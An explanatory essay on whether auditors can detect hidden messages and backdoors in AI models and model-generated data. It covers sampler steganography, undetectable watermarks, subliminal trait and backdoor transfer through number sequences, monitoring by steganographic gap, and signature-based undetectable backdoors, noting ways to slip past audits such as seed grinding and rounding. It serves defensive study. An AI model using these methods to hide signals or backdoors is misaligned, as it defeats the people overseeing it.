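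Planted clique carries over least well to real data, because its thresholds apply to a graph whose links are set by coin tosses. Real networks are full of large natural cliques, such as families and the staff of small companies. If an office of 40 people all know each other, a planted group of 27 no longer stands out, even to an auditor with unlimited time, and finding 27 people who all know each other doesn't prove that anyone planted the group. The problem is still a warning that evidence can be overwhelming in principle but out of reach in practice. Nobody can work out from the figures of 27 and 100 how large that gap is for loan records or web text.

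All of these comparisons also need a reference the auditor can trust. For a random-number generator, everyone accepts a fair coin as the reference. For loan records, the best available reference may be last year's file, and if the same broker supplied it, both files may contain the same 20-bit pattern. The conditional complexity $K(x\,|\,y)$ would then not count the poison as new information.

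## Can hidden signals in a model's outputs be ruled out?

An auditor has no exact probability distribution to compare real loan records against, but text from a language model does have one, because anyone who holds the weights can compute the probability the model gives to every possible next token. Suppose the bank runs short of real records and buys a million synthetic ones written by Snoogle's language model, and the auditor gets the model too. The auditor can calculate how likely the model was to produce each record, but Snoogle may still be able to hide a message in the records that no feasible test of them will reveal. The records can also pass on a trait of the model that wrote them, even if nobody intended it.

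Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph or a page of text. It differs from encryption in hiding that a message exists, not just what it says.

### When a hidden message is perfectly secure

In a well-known puzzle by Gustavus Simmons, two prisoners plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they send. Christian Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998), defined what it would take to defeat the warden. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of innocent letters and $P_S$ the distribution of letters with a hidden message. Cachin measured the difference between them by the relative entropy

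$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

$D$ is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. Cachin called such a scheme perfectly secure. Even a warden with unlimited computing power then learns nothing from a letter about whether it hides a message. If $D$ is small but not zero, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ (with natural logarithms), so the warden's advantage is also small.

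To apply the criterion, the warden has to know what innocent letters look like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody can supply this reference for the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, because collecting harmless examples would require already knowing which ones hide something. The bank's auditor doesn't have this problem, because the declared model defines $P_C$ exactly, but Snoogle can also match $P_C$ exactly.

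### Random choices that carry a message

At each step, a language model assigns probabilities, say 0.5 to "approved", 0.3 to "accepted" and 0.2 to "granted". A separate piece of code, the sampler, draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 selects "approved", one between 0.5 and 0.8 selects "accepted", and anything higher selects "granted".

The text has the right distribution as long as the sampler's random numbers are uniform and independent, wherever they come from. A message encrypted with a truly random key of the same length is itself a string of uniformly random bits. If the sampler uses that string in place of its random numbers, the text has exactly the same distribution as text with no hidden message, which is perfect security in Cachin's sense. If the encryption instead uses a short key and a pseudorandom generator, the two kinds of text are only computationally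 indistinguishable.

How much hidden information fits in an output depends on how uncertain each word choice is. A choice between two equally likely words has room for one bit. If one of the two words has probability 0.99, there is room for only about 0.08 bits on average. Always choosing the most likely word leaves no room, and anyone with the weights could detect a departure from that rule.

### Undetectable watermarks

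The same trick has a benign use. It can let a company recognise text that its own model wrote, without making the text any worse. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, 2023) showed how to do this with a secret key.

They write each token as a string of bits. If the model gives probability $p$ to the next bit being 1, the sampler outputs 1 when its number $u$ is at most $p$. In a watermarked response, the sampler first uses true randomness for a while. It then computes the remaining values of $u$ from the secret key and that opening stretch, using a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. (The opening differs from one response to the next, so the numbers do too.)

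Someone with the key can recompute each $u$ and score the text, adding $\ln(1/u)$ for every 1 and $\ln(1/(1-u))$ for every 0. On text that has nothing to do with the key, the average score per bit is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. On watermarked text the average is

$$\int_0^p \ln\frac{1}{u}\,du + \int_p^1 \ln\frac{1}{1-u}\,du = 1 + h(p),$$

where $h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of that bit, a measure of how uncertain the model was about it. The watermark therefore adds exactly the entropy to the expected score.

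For a 10,000-bit response, unrelated text scores about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100. If the entropy averages 0.05 per bit, watermarked text scores about 500 more, which is five standard deviations and easy to detect. If it averages 0.005, watermarked text scores only about 50 more, which is too small a difference to distinguish from random variation.

Their theorem therefore includes an entropy condition. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after many prompts of its own choosing. With the key, detection almost always succeeds on a response of $L$ bits if the response's empirical entropy is at least of the order of $\lambda\sqrt{L}$, where $\lambda$ sets the level of security. Empirical entropy here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response. A short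 factual answer falls below this threshold, so nobody can recognise it as watermarked, even with the key.

If one-way functions exist, no fast test can reliably detect hidden signals in sampled text, because such a test would also detect these watermarks. Having a copy of Snoogle's model doesn't help the auditor, because no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked records from the model's ordinary outputs.

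### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Steganography needs a sender who wants to hide something, but a model's outputs can also carry hidden signals that nobody put there. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found such a signal in distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs.

The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love owls. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers and threw away any answer that contained anything but numbers in the requested format. They then trained a student, the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems.

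The preference passed to students built on the same base model as their teacher, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and its core fits in a few lines. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, with $\delta$ small. Pick any inputs, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. Compare that with the teacher's own change:

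$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs were about. If the teacher got $\delta$ from a small training step that increased its preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also increases the student's preference for owls or leaves it unchanged.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof covers only one step from a shared starting point. Real training takes thousands. The proof also gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be far too small to matter. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students copy only the classifiers' outputs on handwritten digits. Students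 built as convolutional networks, a common design, picked up almost none of the confusion, while those built as narrow networks of a simpler kind made the swap at about 41% of the teacher's rate.

### What later experiments changed

Several groups tested how robust the effect is in 2026, and they disagree. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is fragile. LoRA reduces the computing needed to train a model further by freezing its weights and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called the rank. In one of their Qwen experiments, a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but the same student's preference fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. The effect faded at much higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

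Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the mechanism in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding the vectors for these animals did not change the model's preferences either. On this account, transfer between different models is weak because they represent the same concept differently. Transfer also failed with plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm.

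The newest evidence casts doubt on these limits, which would have reassured an auditor. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained the effect in a small open model, Pythia-160M, by training all its weights with plain gradient descent. They also found transfer between models that shared neither initial weights nor training data, and even between different architectures, though it was usually much weaker in these cases. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points and a maximum of 61.1.

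The strongest of these transfers between Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's language ability, so they may be weak evidence about commercial distillation. Still, when the student has a different base model, it is now reasonable to expect a weaker effect rather than none. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites separate work in which traits transferred between models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions instead of continuing numbers.

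Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal comes from number frequencies alone. They replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often each number had come first in an answer. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. An auditor with a sample from an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare these frequencies. If they had shifted, the auditor would know that the teacher differs from the copy, but not that the difference is related to owls.

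### A backdoor in a list of numbers

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a fondness for owls, even though it doesn't show up as readily in ordinary questioning. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with a woman's name and 0.0% of the others. Students built on the same base model then trained on about 90,000 of the teachers' number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on the others. On names that the teachers hadn't seen in training, the rate was 20.2%.

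These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote. A bank that buys a file gets only the numbers, and the effect is far weaker with those alone. A student trained on them needed 4.5 million sequences, and it answered in French on 17.0% of the triggering prompts at its best and 8.5% at the end of training. Dubiński and colleagues stress that this is an existence proof in a deliberately artificial setting.

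It is still enough to defeat an auditor who certifies model-generated data by reading them. Those numbers contained no trigger or bad behaviour to find. Filtering out suspicious content fails for the same reason. Rewriting the data may also fail, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden transfer can survive faithful paraphrase. The auditor would do better to ask which model wrote the data, who controlled it, and whether that model shares a base model with the one the bank is about to train.

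An auditor can also train a model on the data and examine the result. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) do this without knowing what trait to look for. They have one teacher model write datasets for several unrelated tasks, train the same base model separately on each, and compare the changes in the weights. The skills learned differ between tasks, but a trait of the teacher should change the weights in nearly the same way each time. They define the inconsistency of a direction in weight space as the variance of the changes along it, divided by the square of their average. If the trait's inconsistency is a tenth of any skill's, then at most about 1% of their estimate of the trait's direction (by squared length) points away from the trait, apart from small error terms. The auditor can then amplify the change in the estimated direction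 and check which topics appear in the model's outputs. In their tests on animal preferences, the preferred animal appeared in answers to unrelated questions.

The calculation returns a direction even when there is no trait, and Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure that certifies nothing. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the trait that an auditor can't check without knowing what the trait is. A backdoor might not show up under exaggeration unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

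### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues take a different approach, which doesn't need a reference distribution. People hide messages in order to use them, so the auditor can measure how useful a text is to different readers. One reader, the Receiver, may know the code. The other, the Sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt a task with the text and without it. Writing $U$ for the best average score that each can reach, the *steganographic gap* is

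$$\Delta = \left(U_{\text{rec}}^{\text{with}} - U_{\text{rec}}^{\text{without}}\right) - \left(U_{\text{sen}}^{\text{with}} - U_{\text{sen}}^{\text{without}}\right).$$

A positive gap means the text contains something the Receiver can use and the Sentinel can't. In principle, measuring this gap can detect even perfectly secure steganography, because the gap depends on what the readers do with the text rather than on how the text looks.

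In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips while writing its notes in code words for heads and tails. The notes raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. They helped a model that had not learned the code by only about 4 points, so that model missed 92% of the useful information. A Sentinel that knew half the code words missed 29% of it.

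A gap of zero rules out little. It applies only to the task, Receiver and Sentinel tested. When Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some worked solutions but left the digits alone, the gap was near zero when the task was to get the answer, but large when the task was to notice remarks about being tested. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and conveyed the applicant's nationality through a favourable or unfavourable tone. A bank would certainly want to know about this, but there was no positive gap because any capable model could read the tone as well.

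The method also requires that the auditor can replay the text to both readers and safely score their responses, and that any effect appears during the test. The last condition fails for a backdoor carried in training data, because the student behaves normally until someone uses a woman's name. A Receiver that ignored the message while the auditor was watching would also pass.

### Looking inside the model

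*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies models that an attacker has trained to encode a secret from the prompt in fluent, harmless-looking replies. The traditional test compares the replies with those of the original model, but any further training changes a model's replies. The paper proves that replies can carry a large amount of hidden data without changing more than they would under ordinary training. An auditor who has the weights can also look for hidden signals in the activations.

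They instead used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the secret from the model's activations. On the later layers, probes recovered the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the tampered models than in the originals, even for codes that their classifiers could not break from the replies. The probes can detect the secret because a tampered model has to carry it through its activations in order to write it into its answer.

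This is good evidence against the kind of tampering they studied. But the probe requires the original model for comparison and some idea of which secret to look for. If it finds nothing, that supports only the claim that this search found no secret. The probe would also miss the sampler trick, which leaves the weights unchanged and hides the signal entirely in the choice of random numbers.

### Running the model again

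An auditor can detect the sampler trick by rerunning the model with the weights, the prompts and the random seed for each record, all of which Snoogle declares. If the sampler used a hidden message instead of the declared random numbers, the rerun will produce different words.

Random spot checks work well here, unlike in the search for a trigger, because rerunning a tampered record reveals the tampering. If Snoogle tampered with one record in 1,000, an auditor who reran 3,000 randomly chosen records would catch at least one tampered record with 95% probability.

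Someone other than Snoogle has to choose the seeds. If Snoogle can try a million seeds for each record and keep the one it prefers, it can hide about 20 bits in every record and still pass. The rerun also may not match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, and a tiny difference can change which word is chosen when two are nearly tied. Suppose the auditor has to accept either of two words at 1% of positions. A million records of 100 tokens each could then hide a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

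If the seeds are trustworthy and the arithmetic is exact, this check is much stronger than the other two. It proves that the weights, prompts and seeds fully determine the records, so no message can enter through the sampler. But it can't rule out signals that come from the weights. An auditor who reran the teachers in the French experiment with the right seeds would find every number correct, and a student trained on those numbers could still learn to answer in French.

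## Does undecidability settle the matter for neural networks?

Rerunning a model can show that its weights produced a given set of records, but not what the same weights would do with an untried input. To find that out, an auditor has to analyse the model itself. Some researchers argue that no auditor can do this in general, relying on a theorem about computer programs that H. G. Rice published in 1953.

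Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, not how it computes it. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) calls a property *extensional* if any two programs that give the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. Running time is not extensional, since two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and some don't. Rice proved that every non-trivial extensional property is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether that program has the property.

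Applied to backdoors, the argument runs:

1. Having no backdoor is a non-trivial property of what a model computes.
2. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program.
3. A model is a program, so no audit can decide whether it has a backdoor.

### A trigger five billion characters long

To see why the theorem holds, suppose an auditor had a tool that could always determine from a loan program's code whether it had a trigger. Let M be any other program. For example, M might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists. We can then write a loan program that counts the characters in the applicant's address, runs M for that many steps, and approves the loan if M has stopped by then. Otherwise it applies the bank's ordinary rules.

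If M never stops, this program always follows the ordinary rules. If M stops after five billion steps, anyone whose address has at least five billion characters gets a loan. The auditor's tool would therefore reveal whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every M, so the auditor's tool can't exist.

The example also shows why the theorem doesn't apply to a real classifier that limits the length of its inputs. If the bank's form limits addresses to 200 characters, the auditor only has to run M for 200 steps.

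Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, and "no trigger works" is a property of that kind. The theorem doesn't apply to the claim that nobody planted a backdoor, because that claim is about the model's origin.

The undecidability result is true, but it only rules out a single method that works for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the example of an operating-system kernel that engineers have formally verified. They didn't need a method that would also work on other programs.

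### Finitely many inputs

The argument fails most clearly where it treats a model as an arbitrary program. A neural network with fixed weights does a fixed amount of arithmetic on numbers with a fixed number of bits, and it accepts inputs only up to some maximum size. The question is therefore decidable, because an auditor could in principle run the model on each of its finitely many possible inputs and check the output. If the model samples its words at random, the random seed counts as part of the input.

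It is also hopeless to answer this way. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has $256^{784}$, or about $10^{1888}$, possible versions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has

$$\left(10^5\right)^{1000} = 10^{5000}.$$

The distinction still matters because undecidability would rule out every general method, while a large but finite number of cases rules out only checking them all. For example, we can prove that $x^2 - x$ is even for all whole numbers $x$ without testing any. The practical question is whether similar shortcuts exist for networks.

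### Machines with unlimited memory

Rice's theorem applies to some idealised networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries numbers forward in its memory. Dantsin and Wolpert define a version with infinitely many memory registers, each able to hold a whole number of any size, and prove that every non-trivial property of such machines' input-output behaviour is undecidable. But their machine has all the instructions of a simple general-purpose computer, plus some vector arithmetic. Their proof uses the general-purpose instructions to imitate any other program, so the result is really about computers with unlimited memory. A recurrent network that stores a fixed quantity of 32-bit numbers has finitely many internal states. If any input can bring it into a bad state, then so can an input with no more items than the network has states, and the auditor doesn't need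 to test longer ones.

An agent, meaning a language model that can write files and run code, comes closer to the idealisation. Amer and colleagues cite research showing that models with unbounded context or external memory can carry out any computation. A real disk is finite, so the finite-input reply still strictly holds. But a one-terabyte disk can be in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states, and the agent's behaviour may depend on a program it has yet to download. An auditor who had verified the model's response to every prompt would still have to analyse that program. For agents like this, Rice's theorem is a better guide than the finite-input reply to what an auditor can achieve.

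Amer and colleagues' main theorem is about filters that judge a model's outputs. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce every finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. With an exact filter, anyone could decide whether a string is forbidden by searching for a prompt and random seed that make the model produce it, then checking whether the filter blocks it. The search always succeeds because the model can produce every string. A version of Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide which programs would ever perform a harmful action, so for such a model, every filter meant to block exactly those programs misjudges infinitely many outputs.

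No deployed model with a limit on output length meets the theorem's condition. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit leaves only finitely many forbidden outputs, so an exact filter exists, although no single algorithm can construct one for every limit. The theorem also doesn't imply a minimum error rate, so a filter could misclassify infinitely many outputs and still almost never be wrong in use. Because the theorem concerns outputs and not weights, it has no bearing on whether a given model has a backdoor.

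They add a result that is more useful to someone running an agent. A monitor that sees every action and can stop each one can exactly enforce a ban on a listed set of actions, even though no filter can always determine from a program's text whether it will do something harmful. If the bank's agent can pay out money only through one channel, a monitor can block every payment above \$50,000, whether or not a trigger prompted it. The monitor can't prevent harm from what the agent writes, such as a misleading letter to a customer, unless someone can decide which letters are misleading.

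### A limit on proofs that no audit needs

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that holds however much computing power the auditor has. Let $x$ be a string that records one input, the system's output and the policy that the output should satisfy. Let $P(x)$ mean that the output complies. The theorem is that for any sound formal system able to express such statements, and for all sufficiently large $n$, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

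$$P(x) \;\text{ and }\; K(x) > n.$$

This is true, but only because Chaitin's theorem already prevents the system from proving $K(x) > n$ for large $n$, alone or together with anything else. An auditor only wants to prove $P(x)$ and doesn't need to prove $K(x) > n$.

Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose the policy is "refuse anyone who asks for more than ten times their income", and the application includes a gigabyte of random noise in the comments field. This case has enormous complexity, yet a two-line calculation proves that the decision complied. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Hasan's proposed remedy, in which each output comes with its own proof of compliance, because a fixed checker that could verify all those proofs would be the kind of verifier the conclusion rules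 out. The theorem is also only about single decisions. A certificate for a model has to cover every decision the model could make, and nothing in the theorem rules out a proof that they all comply.

### Sound, complete and fast

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) has a result that does bear on ordinary networks. An AI system is aligned if it behaves as its designers intend. The paper uses two theorems to argue that no procedure for verifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and fast (polynomial-time in the size of the model) all at once.

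One of Agarwal's results is that a fast and sound procedure can't be complete. The proof relies on the fact that a fast procedure can try only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned model and a misaligned one may agree on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input $x$ is greater than a stored number $\theta$, and counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. The versions with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ differ only on inputs between those numbers, so tests on other inputs can't tell them apart. But an auditor with white-box access can read $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05. The proof covers only auditors who send inputs and look at outputs. For them, it shows much the same thing as the example of the ten-token trigger that a million random tests would miss.

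The other theorem is that no sound and complete procedure can be fast. Agarwal derives this from Rice's theorem for architectures that can carry out any computation, and adds that this part doesn't cover deployed language models with a fixed context and finite precision. For ordinary networks, the theorem follows from a result about ReLU networks that Guy Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the Reluplex solver.

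A ReLU network consists of units that each compute $\max(0, r)$, where $r$ is a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer plus a constant. If $r$ is negative, the unit is off and outputs 0. Otherwise it is on and outputs $r$. Once an auditor fixes which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods quickly determine whether any input in a given range produces a given kind of output. But a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, on-off patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

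Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input in a given range makes a network produce a given kind of output is *NP-complete*. The problem is in NP because an auditor can easily check a proposed input by running the network on it. It is complete because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

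A set of test networks from an annual competition for verification tools makes the difficulty concrete. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks that encode logic puzzles of a type called 3-SAT. A puzzle has up to 100 yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". One unit can check that condition by computing

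$$\max(0,\; x_3 - x_1 - x_2),$$

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units for each variable can detect inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The network then gives a particular output only when its input solves the puzzle. If that output is "approve the loan", the solution is a trigger, and proving that no trigger exists means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

NP-completeness describes how the worst cases get harder as networks grow, so it doesn't establish how hard any given network is to check. For example, Agarwal's experiment uses a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, and a quick method that tracks the range of values each unit can take. The method certified the desired property when checking 49% of the target region but failed when checking 64% or more, which the paper presents as confirmation of the theory. The method failed because its ranges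 were too loose. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most $1 + 32 + 496 = 529$ pieces. A slower, exact method would therefore have settled the question by solving at most 529 tiny linear problems, which a laptop could do almost at once.

### Proving that no small patch works

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) uses better bounds to prove claims about a family of triggers. The networks classify handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The family contains every patch of 3 by 3 pixels, in any shades of grey, at any of the 676 possible positions. There are about $3 \times 10^{24}$ such triggers, far too many to try one at a time.

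Their method takes a set of images, a target digit and a position for the patch. It treats the nine pixels under the patch as unknowns between 0 and 1 and keeps each image's other pixels fixed. It then calculates upper and lower bounds for each unit, layer by layer, as linear functions of the previous layer's outputs. For example, if a unit's sum $r$ can be anywhere from $-1$ to 2, its output $\max(0, r)$ is never more than $\tfrac{2}{3}(r+1)$. The bounds at the final layer give conditions that the nine pixels would have to meet for the network to choose the target digit.

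Each image gives its own conditions, but the nine unknowns are the same for every image because the attacker uses one patch. A solver looks for values that meet all the conditions. If there are none, no patch in that position can work on every image, and the method moves on to the next position. A single image is often enough to rule out a position. If the solver finds values, they may be a false alarm, because the bounds allow outputs that the network can't produce. The method then tests the values on the network, searches for a real trigger if they fail, and reports "unknown" if it finds none.

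Pham and Sun ran this on 51 networks, with ten target digits for each and the first 100 test images. They proved 455 of the 510 cases. Checking the largest fully connected network, which had three layers of 1,024 units, took almost four hours per digit on average.

The proofs in those cases rule out only patches that work on all 100 images. A patch that turned 99 of them into the target digit could still exist, and real backdoors rarely work every time. So Pham and Sun added a statistical step. If some patch worked on at least 90% of all images, it would work on every image in a random set of five at least $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time. The auditor could then prove that no patch works on all five images for at most about 41% of such sets. If the auditor succeeds on far more than that, a patch that works on 90% of images is unlikely to exist. For one small network and the target digit 0, 95 random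 sets were enough to conclude this with the error rate set at 1%.

They tried this step on six small networks. With sets of five and a 90% threshold, it succeeded for all ten digits on three networks and for nine digits on a fourth. When they lowered the threshold to 80%, they found working triggers for two digits in a network trained only on clean data, so nobody had planted these triggers either.

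This claim is about a family of triggers, and it is proved except for the sampling. It doesn't cover a 4-by-4-pixel patch, and Pham and Sun exclude triggers that vary from image to image, as Snoogle's vary from customer to customer.

### How large a network can be

An auditor can cover triggers that vary with the input by proving, for one input at a time, that no change within some limit alters the answer. Such a proof covers every trigger within the limit, with or without a secret key. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained specifically to make these proofs easier. On small colour photographs, one network classified 83.54% of test images correctly. When every colour value could change by up to 2 parts in 255, the leading solver could prove that the answer stayed correct for 66.04% of them. With a limit of 8 parts in 255, a network of the same design was right on 57.19% and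 provably right on 35.49%. Such proofs are possible, but they fail for many images even when the changes are too small to notice, and a sticker on a road sign changes its pixels by much more than these limits.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The organisers set 18 problems for it, ranging from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, but this does not mean that anyone completed the proofs. Parameter counts can also be misleading, since another network in the competition has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Two of the image classifiers use transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with a billion parameters is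 more than 10,000 times larger than either of them.

Even a completed proof depends on the tool that produced it and on the arithmetic it assumes. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but real chips round. The competition checks each claimed counterexample by running the network in a fixed software environment, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to a boundary may give different results in other environments. Someone who knew which chips the bank used could try to design a trigger that exploits the rounding. Verifiers can also have bugs, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months under the direction of a team at Stony Brook University. Vibecheck may be excellent, but a bank that relied on its proofs would want someone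 to have checked the tool itself.

None of this is prohibitive for small networks with a few numerical inputs. A standard test case in the competition is a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 units. The properties to be proved cover whole ranges of flight conditions. A loan classifier that uses only age, income and loan amount is of a similar size. An auditor could put two copies of it side by side and have a solver search for applications that differ only in the last two digits of the amount but get different decisions. Some of the competition's problems already compare two inputs in this way, for example to prove that a larger input always gives a larger output.

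The solver would probably find a case even in a classifier with no backdoor, because any classifier has some applicants so close to the approval threshold that a \$50 change flips the decision. The auditor would have to prove something weaker, such as that these digits never move an applicant's score by more than a small amount. That would still rule out a trigger in these digits that could get an application far below the threshold approved. The address would need a separate property, and for a language model the auditor would first have to express "a harmful answer" as a formula about the outputs.

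A solver that runs out of time leaves the auditor with no proof either way. Most timeouts probably happen only because the network is large or awkward to analyze, but Snoogle chooses the weights and could deliberately build in a problem that no known solver can finish.

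## Can a backdoor be hidden from an auditor who has all the weights?

When a solver times out, the auditor knows that the question is still open. It would be worse if Snoogle's model passed every check anyone has time to run, as an honest model would, while Snoogle could still flip its decisions at will. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that such models exist under some standard cryptographic assumptions. Against an auditor with all the weights, their proofs cover only a few simple kinds of network, and later researchers have tried to extend them. What each result means for a bank depends largely on which honest model the backdoored one resembles.

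### The honest trainer in the definition

Besides Snoogle's two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate, the definition of an undetectable backdoor needs an honest one, Train. Let $h$ be the classifier that Train returns and $\tilde h$ the one that Backdoor returns. If 1 stands for "approve" and $-1$ for "refuse", Activate has to turn an input $x$ into an input $x'$ for which

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x),$$

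where $\gamma$ limits the size of the change. Undetectability means that $\tilde h$ and $h$ are computationally indistinguishable.

$\tilde h$ must be as accurate as $h$, because otherwise an efficient test could tell them apart by measuring their accuracy on a sample. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must also be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

The definition compares Backdoor only with Train, which need not be a method that anyone uses. If Train produced strange-looking models, a backdoored model could look equally strange and still count as undetectable.

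### A signature check inside the classifier

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a crude backdoor for contrast. The model checks whether the lowest-order bits of the input contain a password, and the backdoor activates if they do. Random tests will almost never find the password, but anyone with the weights can read it and use it.

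Digital signatures remove that weakness. The signer keeps a private key for signing messages and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check a signature. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing genuine signatures on many others. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat every input as a message followed by a possible signature. The original classifier runs as usual, while an added circuit checks the signature with the public key and overrides the decision if the signature is valid. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle signs the main part of the input and writes the signature into the low-order bits. (A common scheme produces signatures of 512 bits. That is too many for a loan amount, but they would fit into the lowest bits of a small image.)

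A backdoor based on digital signatures can be added to any classifier, without access to the training data. An auditor with black-box access cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, because that would require forging a signature. The same is true of an auditor who has the weights, because the weights contain only the public key.

The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A customer who buys Snoogle's profile-cleaning service can't use the result to clean a neighbour's application, and the bank couldn't clean a new application even if it obtained a thousand others in their original and cleaned forms.

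However, an auditor with the weights may well notice that the classifier contains a signature checker. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, opening the black box might reveal that the model is backdoored but would never let anyone reverse-engineer the backdoor. Noticing it would be enough for a bank, which could then reject the model. Hiding the checker may still be possible. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so a deeper classifier would not need extra layers, but they don't prove that such a check would be hard to spot.

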